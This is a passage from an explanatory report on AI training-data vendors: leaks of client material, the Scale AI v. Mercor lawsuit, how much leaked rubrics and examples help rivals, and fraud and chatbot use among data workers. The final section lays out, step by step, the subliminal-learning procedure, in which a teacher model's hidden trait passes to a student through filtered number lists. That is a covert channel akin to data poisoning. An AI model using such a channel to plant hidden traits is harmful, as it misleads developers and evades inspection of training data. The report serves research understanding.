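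Vendors are not necessarily more careless than their clients, because AI developers also leave files open to the public. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a publicly accessible Anthropic data store contained documents about an unreleased model and an invitation-only retreat.

### Codenames and their limits

Vendors use codenames to keep data workers from knowing whose model they are training, and Futurism reports that Mercor's recruits have no idea. Codenames make casual leaks less harmful, because a worker who complains online about "Cabbage Patch" reveals nothing to readers who don't know what the name refers to. They also cost little, which probably explains why vendors rely on them so heavily.

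Workers can often guess who the client is. Some of the Google manuals at Scale still had Google's branding on them, according to Ticong. Workers can also ask the model who made it, although models sometimes get this wrong. They may recognise the model's style from using the public version, and prompts may mention the client's products. If workers train a model to sing and a company launches a singing chatbot three months later, they can guess that the company was the client.

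A codename can also stop protecting a client once the press links the two. When Business Insider connected Project Xylophone with xAI, everyone who had worked on it learned who the client was, including people who had left long before. This made any notes or screenshots they had kept more valuable. The name Project Lily likewise gave OpenAI no protection once 404 Media had obtained documents about the project.

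A worker who never identifies the client can still carry information from one developer to another. Mercor works for both Google and its rivals, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* (2026), and specialists can also sign up with several vendors. If a second client asks the physician from the warfarin example to write new rubrics, the physician will probably use similar weights, out of habit or because they seemed sensible. No files pass between the clients, and the physician may not realise that the client has changed.

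One physician's habits reveal little about a training method, but several hundred people moving between the same projects could reveal more, and a vendor's project managers could reveal even more. There seems to be no public case of a developer tracing this kind of leak, and it is hard to see how one could.

Information may also flow in the opposite direction, from a data worker's other employer into an AI model. PYMNTS reports that some of the contractors suing Mercor allege the company trained clients' models on material that other businesses may own. Mercor disputes this, but a banker asked to produce a realistic financial model on a short deadline could be tempted to submit one from their work laptop. The leak would then harm a bank that had never dealt with Mercor, and the AI developer might train on stolen documents without knowing it.

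### What data workers post and describe

The best-known case of data workers posting a client's material involved Roomba vacuum cleaners. In 2020, iRobot was testing new versions that photographed the homes they cleaned. It sent about two million images to Scale AI, whose workers labelled furniture and other objects so that the robot could learn to recognise them. Gig workers in Venezuela shared some of the images in closed Facebook and Discord groups. One showed a woman sitting on the toilet, and another showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor with his face visible, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).

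The workers had set up these groups to exchange advice on payments and on labelling tricky objects. They seem to have wanted help with their work, and perhaps some company, rather than money or revenge. People who can't get a quick answer from their project manager will ask each other somewhere the manager can't see. A vendor can meet the same need with less risk by providing a chat channel inside the project, if someone answers the questions.

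MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images and revealed the leak in December 2022, about two years after the project. Fifteen out of two million is roughly one in 130,000, but that is a minimum. The magazine's follow-up article, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), judged that other images had probably reached the internet too. The magazine knew of these 15 only because someone had sent it the screenshots.

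iRobot and Scale both said that sharing the images violated their agreements, and Scale added that the workers had broken their agreements with it. iRobot had also promised its testers that it would vet vendors and hold them to strict confidentiality. The agreements that testers showed to MIT Technology Review mentioned machine learning but never stated outright that other people would look at their pictures. iRobot said that tests involving labelled images had their own specific terms. One tester, who worked in IT for a bank, had expected people to label the footage and didn't mind, but he objected to a system that let a contractor take the data out.

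iRobot ended its contract with Scale shortly after the magazine asked for comment, and said it had notified the people in the 15 images. The case is old, and household photographs are very different from a rubric. But the same thing could easily happen with a chatbot project, where a worker who is confused by a guideline can photograph the screen with a phone and ask strangers what it means.

In February 2026, employees of Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, deliberately exposed a client's practices by telling two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The footage showed people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. A lawsuit against Meta followed, according to Gioino's *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (2026). Digital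 Trends reports that Britain's data protection regulator called the situation "concerning" and that Kenya's opened an investigation.

The Sama workers described the footage, but the reports don't suggest that they published any of it. The people filmed had already lost their privacy when strangers in Nairobi watched them. The workers' accounts exposed Meta by revealing that this viewing was taking place. Tighter secrecy would have protected Meta from embarrassment, but it would also have hidden the practice from customers and regulators, who had good reason to want to know.

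Less than two months after the newspapers published the story, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama says it met all of them, and a Kenyan workers' organisation believes Meta wanted to silence the staff. Redundancy notices went to 1,108 people, and data workers elsewhere may now be less willing to report problems.

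### Scale AI v. Mercor

Vendors' managers know more than data workers do, and competitors want to hire them. On 3 September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in the federal court for Northern California. Ling had joined Mercor the month before.

Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, and that he met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working for Scale. Many of the documents supposedly concerned one large client. Scale also claims that Ling approached this client on Mercor's behalf before leaving Scale, according to Claims Journal (2025). Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets* reports that Scale calls the client "Customer A" in its complaint and values the business at millions of dollars. Scale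 wants damages, the return of the documents and an order barring Mercor from using them.

Mercor doesn't deny that the files existed. Its co-founder Surya Midha said Ling had told the company about old documents in a personal Drive, that Mercor had never accessed them, and that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files. Scale replied that this would destroy key evidence, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Scale also says Mercor's lawyer conceded that the documents were still on Ling's Drive and that Ling was working on the large client's account. Ling wrote on social media that he had never used the files and had meant no harm.

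The dispute therefore seems to be mainly about what Ling and Mercor did with the documents, which may be hard to prove. Google's records could show whether Ling opened or shared the files after he changed jobs, but not whether he remembered their contents during a sales call.

No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, and Law360's page on the case, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists only news of the filing. In a similar dispute in the same court, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal secrets. Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

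Scale's case may do better than xAI's because its allegations are more specific, citing particular downloads and an approach to a particular client. But Lin's reasoning leaves companies with little protection against what former employees remember and take to a new employer. Companies are still suing, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe such suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees.

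Scale is suing over its own secret strategy for serving a client and winning more business. Customer A, by contrast, may not much mind that Mercor's new manager already understood its needs if it wanted to hire Mercor anyway. It would object if the documents contained its training plans and Mercor used them in work for another developer. Nothing in the reports of the complaint suggests that this happened, and Customer A has not joined the case.

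### Comparing the routes

These leaks differ in who received the information and in how anyone found out.

| Route | What was exposed | To whom | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open files at Scale AI | Clients' manuals, prompts and speech samples, and workers' details | Anyone with the link | Journalists opened the files |
| Open files at Surge AI | Safety guidelines and a list of websites | Anyone who found them | Journalists opened the files |
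| Posts by data workers (iRobot) | At least 15 images from people's homes | Closed groups of other workers | Magazine received screenshots two years later |
| Workers speaking to the press (Sama) | Descriptions of customers' private video | The public | Workers chose to reveal it |
| A manager changing employers (Scale AI v. Mercor) | More than 100 business documents, allegedly | A personal Google Drive; Mercor denies access | Scale complained to Mercor, then sued |
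| Data workers moving between clients | Remembered standards and methods | Another developer | No known case |

Open files are the most serious of these routes for training secrets because they can reach the largest audience and may contain a developer's actual instructions. Images and video do more harm to the people in them. A manager's files may be the most useful to a competitor because the manager can explain them.

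Journalists revealed most of these leaks to the public, and Scale and Surge restricted access to their files only after journalists had asked about them. The known cases are probably a poor sample of all leaks, because a competitor who found Google's manuals would have had good reason to read them and tell no one.

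## How much would leaked training methods help a rival?

The benefit to a rival depends on what leaks and how soon the rival gets it. A rival could train on finished examples and rubrics almost at once, whereas guidelines and project lists would mainly save its researchers some trial and error. Experiments show that one or two thousand well-chosen items can noticeably improve a model. But rivals can often buy or generate similar material, and much of what leaks loses value as models improve. There is no documented case of an AI developer using data leaked from a vendor.

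### Finished examples

A rival that obtained a vendor's worked solutions could use them for supervised fine-tuning without knowing how the original client trained its models, and it might not need many. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on 1,000 examples greatly improved a model's mathematics.

The researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted items and any question that either of two open models could solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, generally favouring those with longer reasoning from Gemini. They used this set to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuning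 it took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips.

| Model | AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | MATH500 (500 competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, made to think for longer | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
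| DeepSeek's 32B model, 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

To make the model think for longer, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to check its work. The rise from 26.7% to 50% on AIME amounts to seven more correct answers, because the test has so few problems.

How the researchers chose the examples also mattered. Training on a random 1,000 from the cleaned pool gave only 36.7% on AIME. But training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, so a rival that did not know the selection method could have matched the result by using everything. That took 394 chip-hours instead of 7, which adds perhaps a thousand dollars at typical rental prices. The selection method would be worth much more if people had to write the examples, because 59,000 expert solutions cost far more than 1,000.

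An important objection is that the base model already had most of the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues themselves suggest that Qwen had seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the example answers correct, which fits this explanation, since the model can hardly have learned mathematical facts from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the result.

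Models without that background need far more data. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained small agents from scratch. In one simulated environment, an agent completed 5.2% of tasks after training on the smallest set of demonstrations, 7.5% with 8,020 recorded steps, and 67.2% with the largest set. These agents were thousands of times smaller than Qwen, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a small leak would help most when the rival already has a strong base model, but such a rival could probably bring out the same ability with other examples.

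A rival could also get those examples legally, or at least without a break-in. The *s1* examples came from Gemini, a competitor's product, through its ordinary API. Developers can now also generate useful examples by machine. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (2026), training on 10,000 machine-made mathematics examples raised the newer Qwen3.8-27B's score on hard competition problems from 56.3% to 62.5%.

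Training examples lose their value to a rival once its own model can write equally good ones. In early 2025, *s1* selected questions that two models failed to answer correctly. Today's models would easily solve many of them and learn little from the rest.

### Expert tasks for agents

Machine-made data suits mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to replace expert tasks from law or banking this way, and vendors have published several experiments on the value of such tasks. Mercor reported in January 2026 that training on fewer than 1,000 expert tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents, the company's test of professional work (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026). *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, rose from 17th to 4th place after training on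 almost 2,000 tasks. In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), training on 1,928 tasks raised a much larger Qwen model's score from 16.11% to 27.29%.

These gains partly carry over to other tasks. Surge AI's Corecraft model, trained on 1,000 tasks in an invented computer-parts shop, also improved on outside tests it had not trained for. Mehta and colleagues report that its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on a test of retail customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on one that includes managing servers and grading coursework.

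Both vendors sell such data. Neither experiment compared expert-written tasks with cheaper, machine-written ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on experts. Mercor's engineers also raised a smaller model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training, by fixing faults in the tools and software around it. They estimated that this gain was about as large as the gain from one full pass through the training tasks.

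A partial leak would be less useful than these results suggest. Each Mercor task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents and working email and chat servers. A rival with only the prompts and rubrics would have to rebuild these simulations before it could train a model on the tasks.

The tasks also become outdated quickly. In January 2026, the best agents that Vidgen and colleagues tested scored under 25% on APEX-Agents at the first attempt. By late 2026, Mercor listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The Qwen model's 27.29% would have beaten all of the agents tested in January, but it is now about a third of the best score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* notes that vendors therefore have a reason to sell each product to as many customers as they can before it loses its value.

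### Rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from Scale AI, compared rubrics with other training signals. As in Corecraft, the model in training makes 16 attempts and a second model checks them, but here some criteria can count for more than others. In the simplest version, the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

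The method phrases every criterion positively, so the warfarin rubric's penalty for recommending a dose of ibuprofen would become 6 points for not recommending one. Answer A would then earn 18 of 25 points, a reward of 0.72, and answer B would earn 21, a reward of 0.84. In another version, which worked slightly better, the second model reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark out of 10.

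The researchers tried this second version on HealthBench, the medical test. They trained a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters) on about 3,500 of the test's prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What guided the training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| A model's overall mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A model's mark after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
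| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

On these figures, the physicians' rubrics would be more useful to a thief than their answers. A rubric can also grade any answer the rival's own model produces. But the physicians' rubrics beat those written by an unaided model by only 2.8 points, and a model given good reference answers wrote rubrics that did as well as the physicians'. This finding is more believable because it runs against the commercial interest of Scale, which sells expert rubrics.

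The criteria in a leaked rubric may matter more than the weights attached to them. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others, the score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. The experiment covered one small model in one field, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, which could inflate the rubric methods' scores. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every detail of a leaked rubric is valuable.

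Rubrics can help even when software can check the final answer, because they can also penalise bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics with automatic checks did better than using either alone. A rubric stops being useful once the model meets nearly all its criteria. If every attempt earns the same reward, training cannot favour any of them.

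### Preference data, guidelines and project lists

Preference data is harder to reuse. A rival could train a reward model on it, but Gunjal and colleagues note that this takes many comparisons and that such reward models tend to learn superficial habits, such as favouring long answers. The data also compares answers from one version of the client's model, so it becomes a worse guide as the rival's model comes to write different answers with different mistakes. There is little public evidence on how fast this happens. The rival could instead keep only the winning answers and train its model to imitate them.

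Guidelines may be more valuable, although no public experiment has measured their value. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, argues that a rival can copy a dataset more easily than a training method. A competitor could give leaked guidelines to its own data workers, or have a model turn them into rubrics. Successive drafts would also show which approaches the client had abandoned. General principles, such as how to weigh caution against helpfulness, might stay useful for years. Instructions for fixing a particular fault may not help a rival whose model has different faults, and they become obsolete when the fault disappears, as had probably happened with the Bard manuals in Scale AI's public files.

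A leaked project list shows a rival what the client is planning, but gives it nothing to train on. Max Fenkell of Scale AI writes in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that data reflects the priorities of the developers who commissioned it. If a developer orders 2,000 tasks in tax accounting, a rival that sees the order can guess what the developer plans to sell. The list loses most of its value when the product launches. Rivals can also learn some of this from vendors' job adverts, since a sudden search for tax accountants is fairly easy to interpret.

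### Private test questions

Leaked test questions can make a benchmark overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 200-question test, and its developer trains it on 50 of the questions until it memorizes the answers. It now gets those 50 right and 40% of the other 150, for a total of 110, or 55%. Its score has risen by 15 percentage points, but it may be no better at questions it has not seen.

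Engineers sometimes train a model on its test questions on purpose. Before its main training run, Mercor trained a model repeatedly on just 32 tasks, because a system that cannot learn even those has a fault somewhere. The resulting score doesn't measure the model's skill. A score is equally uninformative when test questions get into the training data by accident, but the developer may not know this.

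A rival gains less from cheating on a private test than on a public one, because outsiders never see the score. It would gain more by keeping the questions out of training and using them to find its own model's weaknesses. The leak does more harm to the original developer if the questions end up in its own training data, perhaps because someone posted them online or a data worker reused them on another project. Its scores then rise because the model has trained on the questions, and it may stop buying data for a skill the model still lacks.

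Developers can search training data for copies of test questions. The *s1* team removed training questions that shared a run of eight words with a test question. This catches copied text but can miss a reworded version. Writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether a model's score drops is more reliable, but it means paying the experts again.

Public benchmarks have this problem from the start. The APEX-Agents tasks are online, although Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* claims that the full set stays private so that models cannot train on it. Better models presumably account for most of the rise in scores from under 25% to 82.4%, but the scores alone are not enough to rule out that exposure to the questions also contributed.

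### The national-security argument

Soon after the Mercor breach, some commentators argued that it could help China catch up with American AI developers. The investor Garry Tan called the breach a major national security issue, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor data breach exposes candidate profiles tied to PII and video* (2026). Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, makes the case more carefully. Expert data is one of the main reasons models keep improving. The thieves allegedly offered Mercor's data for $1 million without exclusive rights, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A developer could therefore have bought months of expensive work very cheaply.

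The low price could also mean that the data was not worth much. Kannegieter acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much training data leaked, as opposed to information about the experts. He is more worried about future hacks than this one. The material is also more than eight months old, and developers have released several generations of models since.

Chinese developers can also buy similar data legally. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors that sell to them. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* reports a Forbes estimate, citing industry sources, that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this spending covers more than the simulated workplaces in which agents train.

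Mercor has Chinese clients. Its chief executive says they provide less than 1% of revenue and denies helping anyone copy American models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Forbes put the share at about 2% for the second quarter of 2026. Mercor has also published the weights (the trained parameters) of its improved Qwen models, so anyone in China can download a model trained on Mercor's expert tasks.

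An American advocacy group that wants limits on AI data sales to China says that "What once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased", as quoted in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Two House of Representatives committees have also raised concerns about the sales, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Scale AI, which refuses to sell to Chinese developers, welcomes the scrutiny, though restrictions would also hurt its competitors. If Congress restricted sales, stolen data would become more valuable.

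A breach might expose data that a rival cannot buy. Vendors sell Chinese clients many standard datasets, but American developers may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product, according to ChinaTalk. Part of that premium compensates the vendor for lost sales, but it also suggests that developers value keeping some data from rivals. A thief could obtain this exclusive work, along with the guidelines. However, a vendor that has built a product for an American client will avoid repeating its mistakes when it builds a similar one for a Chinese client, so some of the knowledge spreads without a breach.

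A rival can also use distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. American companies have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The rival gets fresh answers from the current model, whereas a stolen dataset goes out of date. However, distillation does not directly reveal the rubrics or failed experiments behind those answers.

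The lack of a documented case is limited evidence, because a company that trained on stolen data would hide it and the finished model might show no obvious trace. But the people making the alarming claims have not shown that any Chinese developer bought Mercor's data, or that its models improved as a result. The breach could have saved a rival some months of work on particular skills, but it is much less likely to have changed the overall balance between American and Chinese AI.

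### Trade-secret protection

US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal statute, also requires that the information have economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Unpublished guidelines and rubrics could meet this definition. But a competitor may lawfully develop the same rubric independently, so a close resemblance does not prove theft.

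A trade secret can stay protected after a developer shares it with a vendor. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their rights if they disclose a secret to people who have no duty to protect it. Developers therefore need confidentiality terms that bind the vendor, its data workers and any other company that supplies workers. A court may also ask whether the developer limited access to the secret and checked that the vendor kept its promises.

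The measures need not be perfect. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant to learn its secret process. A federal appeals court did not expect DuPont to build a roof over the construction site to stop them. A developer whose material was stolen from Mercor could make a similar argument, particularly if it had kept most of the work on its own platform. The developer could sue the thieves and any company that acquired the data when it knew, or had reason to know, that the data was stolen.

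A trade-secret claim over material exposed through Scale AI's open links would be harder to defend, because nobody had to break in. The statute refers to the owner's measures to protect secrecy, so a client might argue that it had required secrecy and Scale had ignored its instructions. That argument would be much weaker if the client knew about the links and kept sending material. Even if the trade-secret claim failed, the client might still be able to sue Scale for breach of contract.

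Wide publication can destroy a trade secret even if the owner was careful. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an order against posting a DVD-copying program because the secret information in it had probably already spread too widely online. A private sale by hackers is less likely to destroy the secret, since most competitors still do not have the information. A developer has good reason to act quickly after a leak, to limit copying and to show that it still treats the material as secret.

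A client has a weaker claim to a standard dataset that the vendor sells to several developers, because any trade secret in it would more naturally belong to the vendor. For exclusive work, the client would still have to prove that a rival obtained the material, which is difficult if the only evidence is that the rival's model has improved at law. No US court appears to have decided such a claim over training data exposed through a labelling vendor. Any ruling will probably come several model generations after the disputed data was current.

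## How do careless or dishonest labels get into training data?

Bad labels get into training data when workers can earn more by cutting corners and the vendor doesn't catch them. Some workers guess, some paste in a chatbot's answer, and some work under another person's name. Most of them probably want money rather than to sabotage a model. Vendors catch many honest mistakes by comparing several workers' answers, but this check can fail when the workers consult the same chatbot. Workers may also submit accurate material that belongs to a former employer.

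### Piece rates and rented accounts

If a task pays $10 and takes an honest worker half an hour, someone who finishes in five minutes by pasting in a chatbot's answer earns $120 an hour instead of $20. Hourly pay removes this temptation but rewards slow work, so vendors that use it need time limits. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers, reports that platforms reduce workers' pay for overtime. A physician who has 30 minutes for a case that needs 40 may read the first answer carefully and skim the second.

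Remote hiring also gives workers a reason to use someone else's identity. Outlier, Scale AI's platform, sets pay by country, so an account registered in Canada can earn far more than one registered in India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts from higher-paid countries. A resident of a rich country passes the identity check and lets someone in a poorer country do the work, and the two split the pay.

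An AlgorithmWatch reporter posing as a resident of Spain joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account using the reporter's identity. He planned to connect through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a VPN. He said he prepared ten such accounts a day. In a second test, the reporters advertised for workers and offered them 40% of an account's earnings. One applicant, who claimed experience in mathematics and chemistry, said a Canadian account owner was already paying 50%.

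The size of this trade is hard to estimate. Briefly's *AI training is booming* mentions at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real and fake accounts, about 40 of which have since been removed. Many of the offers are scams. One seller took $100 from the reporters for an account, demanded another $50 and never delivered it. Outlier also catches some of the fraud, since another man complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, but it did not directly say whether the person who registers also does the work.

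When someone works through a rented account, the vendor no longer knows whether they have the degree that the client asked for, and they can read the client's guidelines without having signed the confidentiality agreement. Their labels may still be good, since they may be well qualified and lose the income if poor work gets the account suspended. One person may also hold several accounts. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes workers who do this in case one account is suspended, and who swap tips on using AI models for their tasks. If two of a worker's accounts receive the same task, the vendor will count one person's opinion twice.

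### Spam on Scale AI's work for Google

In 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI. Contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The spam included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning workers had asked a chatbot for the reasoning they were supposed to write themselves.

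A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients wanted people with particular degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that the team that assigned workers had once sent 800 spammers to the manager's project. Many spammers were paid, and some whom Scale removed came back using a VPN. Scale advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting chatbot text. It also told staff in memos to reject or remove workers from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would have excluded honest workers in those countries and made accounts registered elsewhere more valuable.

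Scale called the story inaccurate and said the documents showed that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. The documents partly support Scale, because supervisors were evidently looking for spam, but they also suggest that the supervisors had trouble keeping up. No published figure shows how much spam reached Google, so there is no good basis for Landymore's suggestion that it might help explain the faults in Google's AI search summaries. Scale's checks also led to errors, including the bans on its leaked list of "mistakenly banned" workers.

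### How often workers use chatbots

Researchers have measured chatbot use by workers on public platforms for small online tasks, but not at the large vendors. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT had written, and it was right about 99% of the time in testing. It flagged 21 of 46 new summaries from the workers (46%) as written by ChatGPT at an ordinary threshold, and 15 (33%) at a strict one.

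The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five as human-written. This is mildly reassuring about false alarms, but with only 46 summaries, the true rate could plausibly have been between 20% and 61%.

A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), used the same task on Prolific, a platform for academic research. About a third of the first 168 workers appeared to have used a chatbot. In a second experiment with 720 workers, an estimated 27.6% of those who received no special instructions used one, compared with 15.9% of those whom the researchers directly asked not to and who saw the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Of the 31 workers who showed the clearest signs of chatbot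 use, only 11 admitted it.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports newer figures from a survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. Participants were counted as chatbot users if they copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or said they had used AI. By this measure, 8% of 50 participants on Prolific had used a chatbot, compared with 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people with many accounts may be responsible for much of the 83.7%.

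The lower figure on Prolific does not show that workers there have become more honest since 2023, because the two studies set different tasks and detected chatbot use differently. A chatbot is more useful for summarising a medical abstract than for giving one's own opinion of drones. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes another Prolific pilot, in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit on chatbot use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

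In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had noticed answers written by chatbots. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. The less experienced researchers may have missed some cases, or may simply have run fewer studies.

Workers at a commercial vendor could use chatbots more or less often than the workers in these studies. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour has more to lose than someone who earns $1 for a summary, and the vendor may be recording the lawyer's screen. But the lawyer's tasks are longer and more tiring, and chatbots have become much better at legal work since the studies.

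### Copied errors and lost variety

Machine-written answers can be good training data. *s1* deliberately used Gemini's answers, and in the Prolific experiments, the summaries that seemed machine-written kept more of the abstracts' important keywords than the others (40.1% against 31.2%). But a developer that buys machine-written answers unknowingly pays experts' rates for text it could have generated itself, and it cannot choose the model or adjust its training to account for them.

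Developers are also most likely to pay for human judgement on tasks where models still make mistakes, and a chatbot that a labeller consults may make the same mistakes. If the physician in the warfarin example relies on a chatbot that also overlooks the antibiotic, the reward model learns the mistake that the developer paid to correct.

Chatbots' answers also tend to resemble one another. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, summaries flagged as machine-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. Xu and Malkin asked their participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected chatbot users chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. A developer trying to collect people's preferences could end up with a chatbot's typical answers instead.

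### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up traits from another model's output that no reader would notice in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
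2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student picked up the teacher's love of cats when the two shared a base model, but not when their models started from different random parameters. Their explanation is that the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the base model. Training another copy to imitate the teacher, even on numbers, changes its parameters in roughly the same direction, so it also acquires the love of cats. There is no reason to expect the same numbers to produce the same change in a model with different parameters.

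Later work has softened this condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison model did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median increase of less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the unrelated model families OLMo and Qwen.

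The effect also depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues argued that it requires LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) partly corrected this, finding that a student whose parameters are all open to change can also acquire the trait if it receives far more data. With about 25,800 number lists, such a student named the cat only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on.

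The effect also occurs with more ordinary training tasks than number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight other kinds of task. When the task was to write summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student model almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

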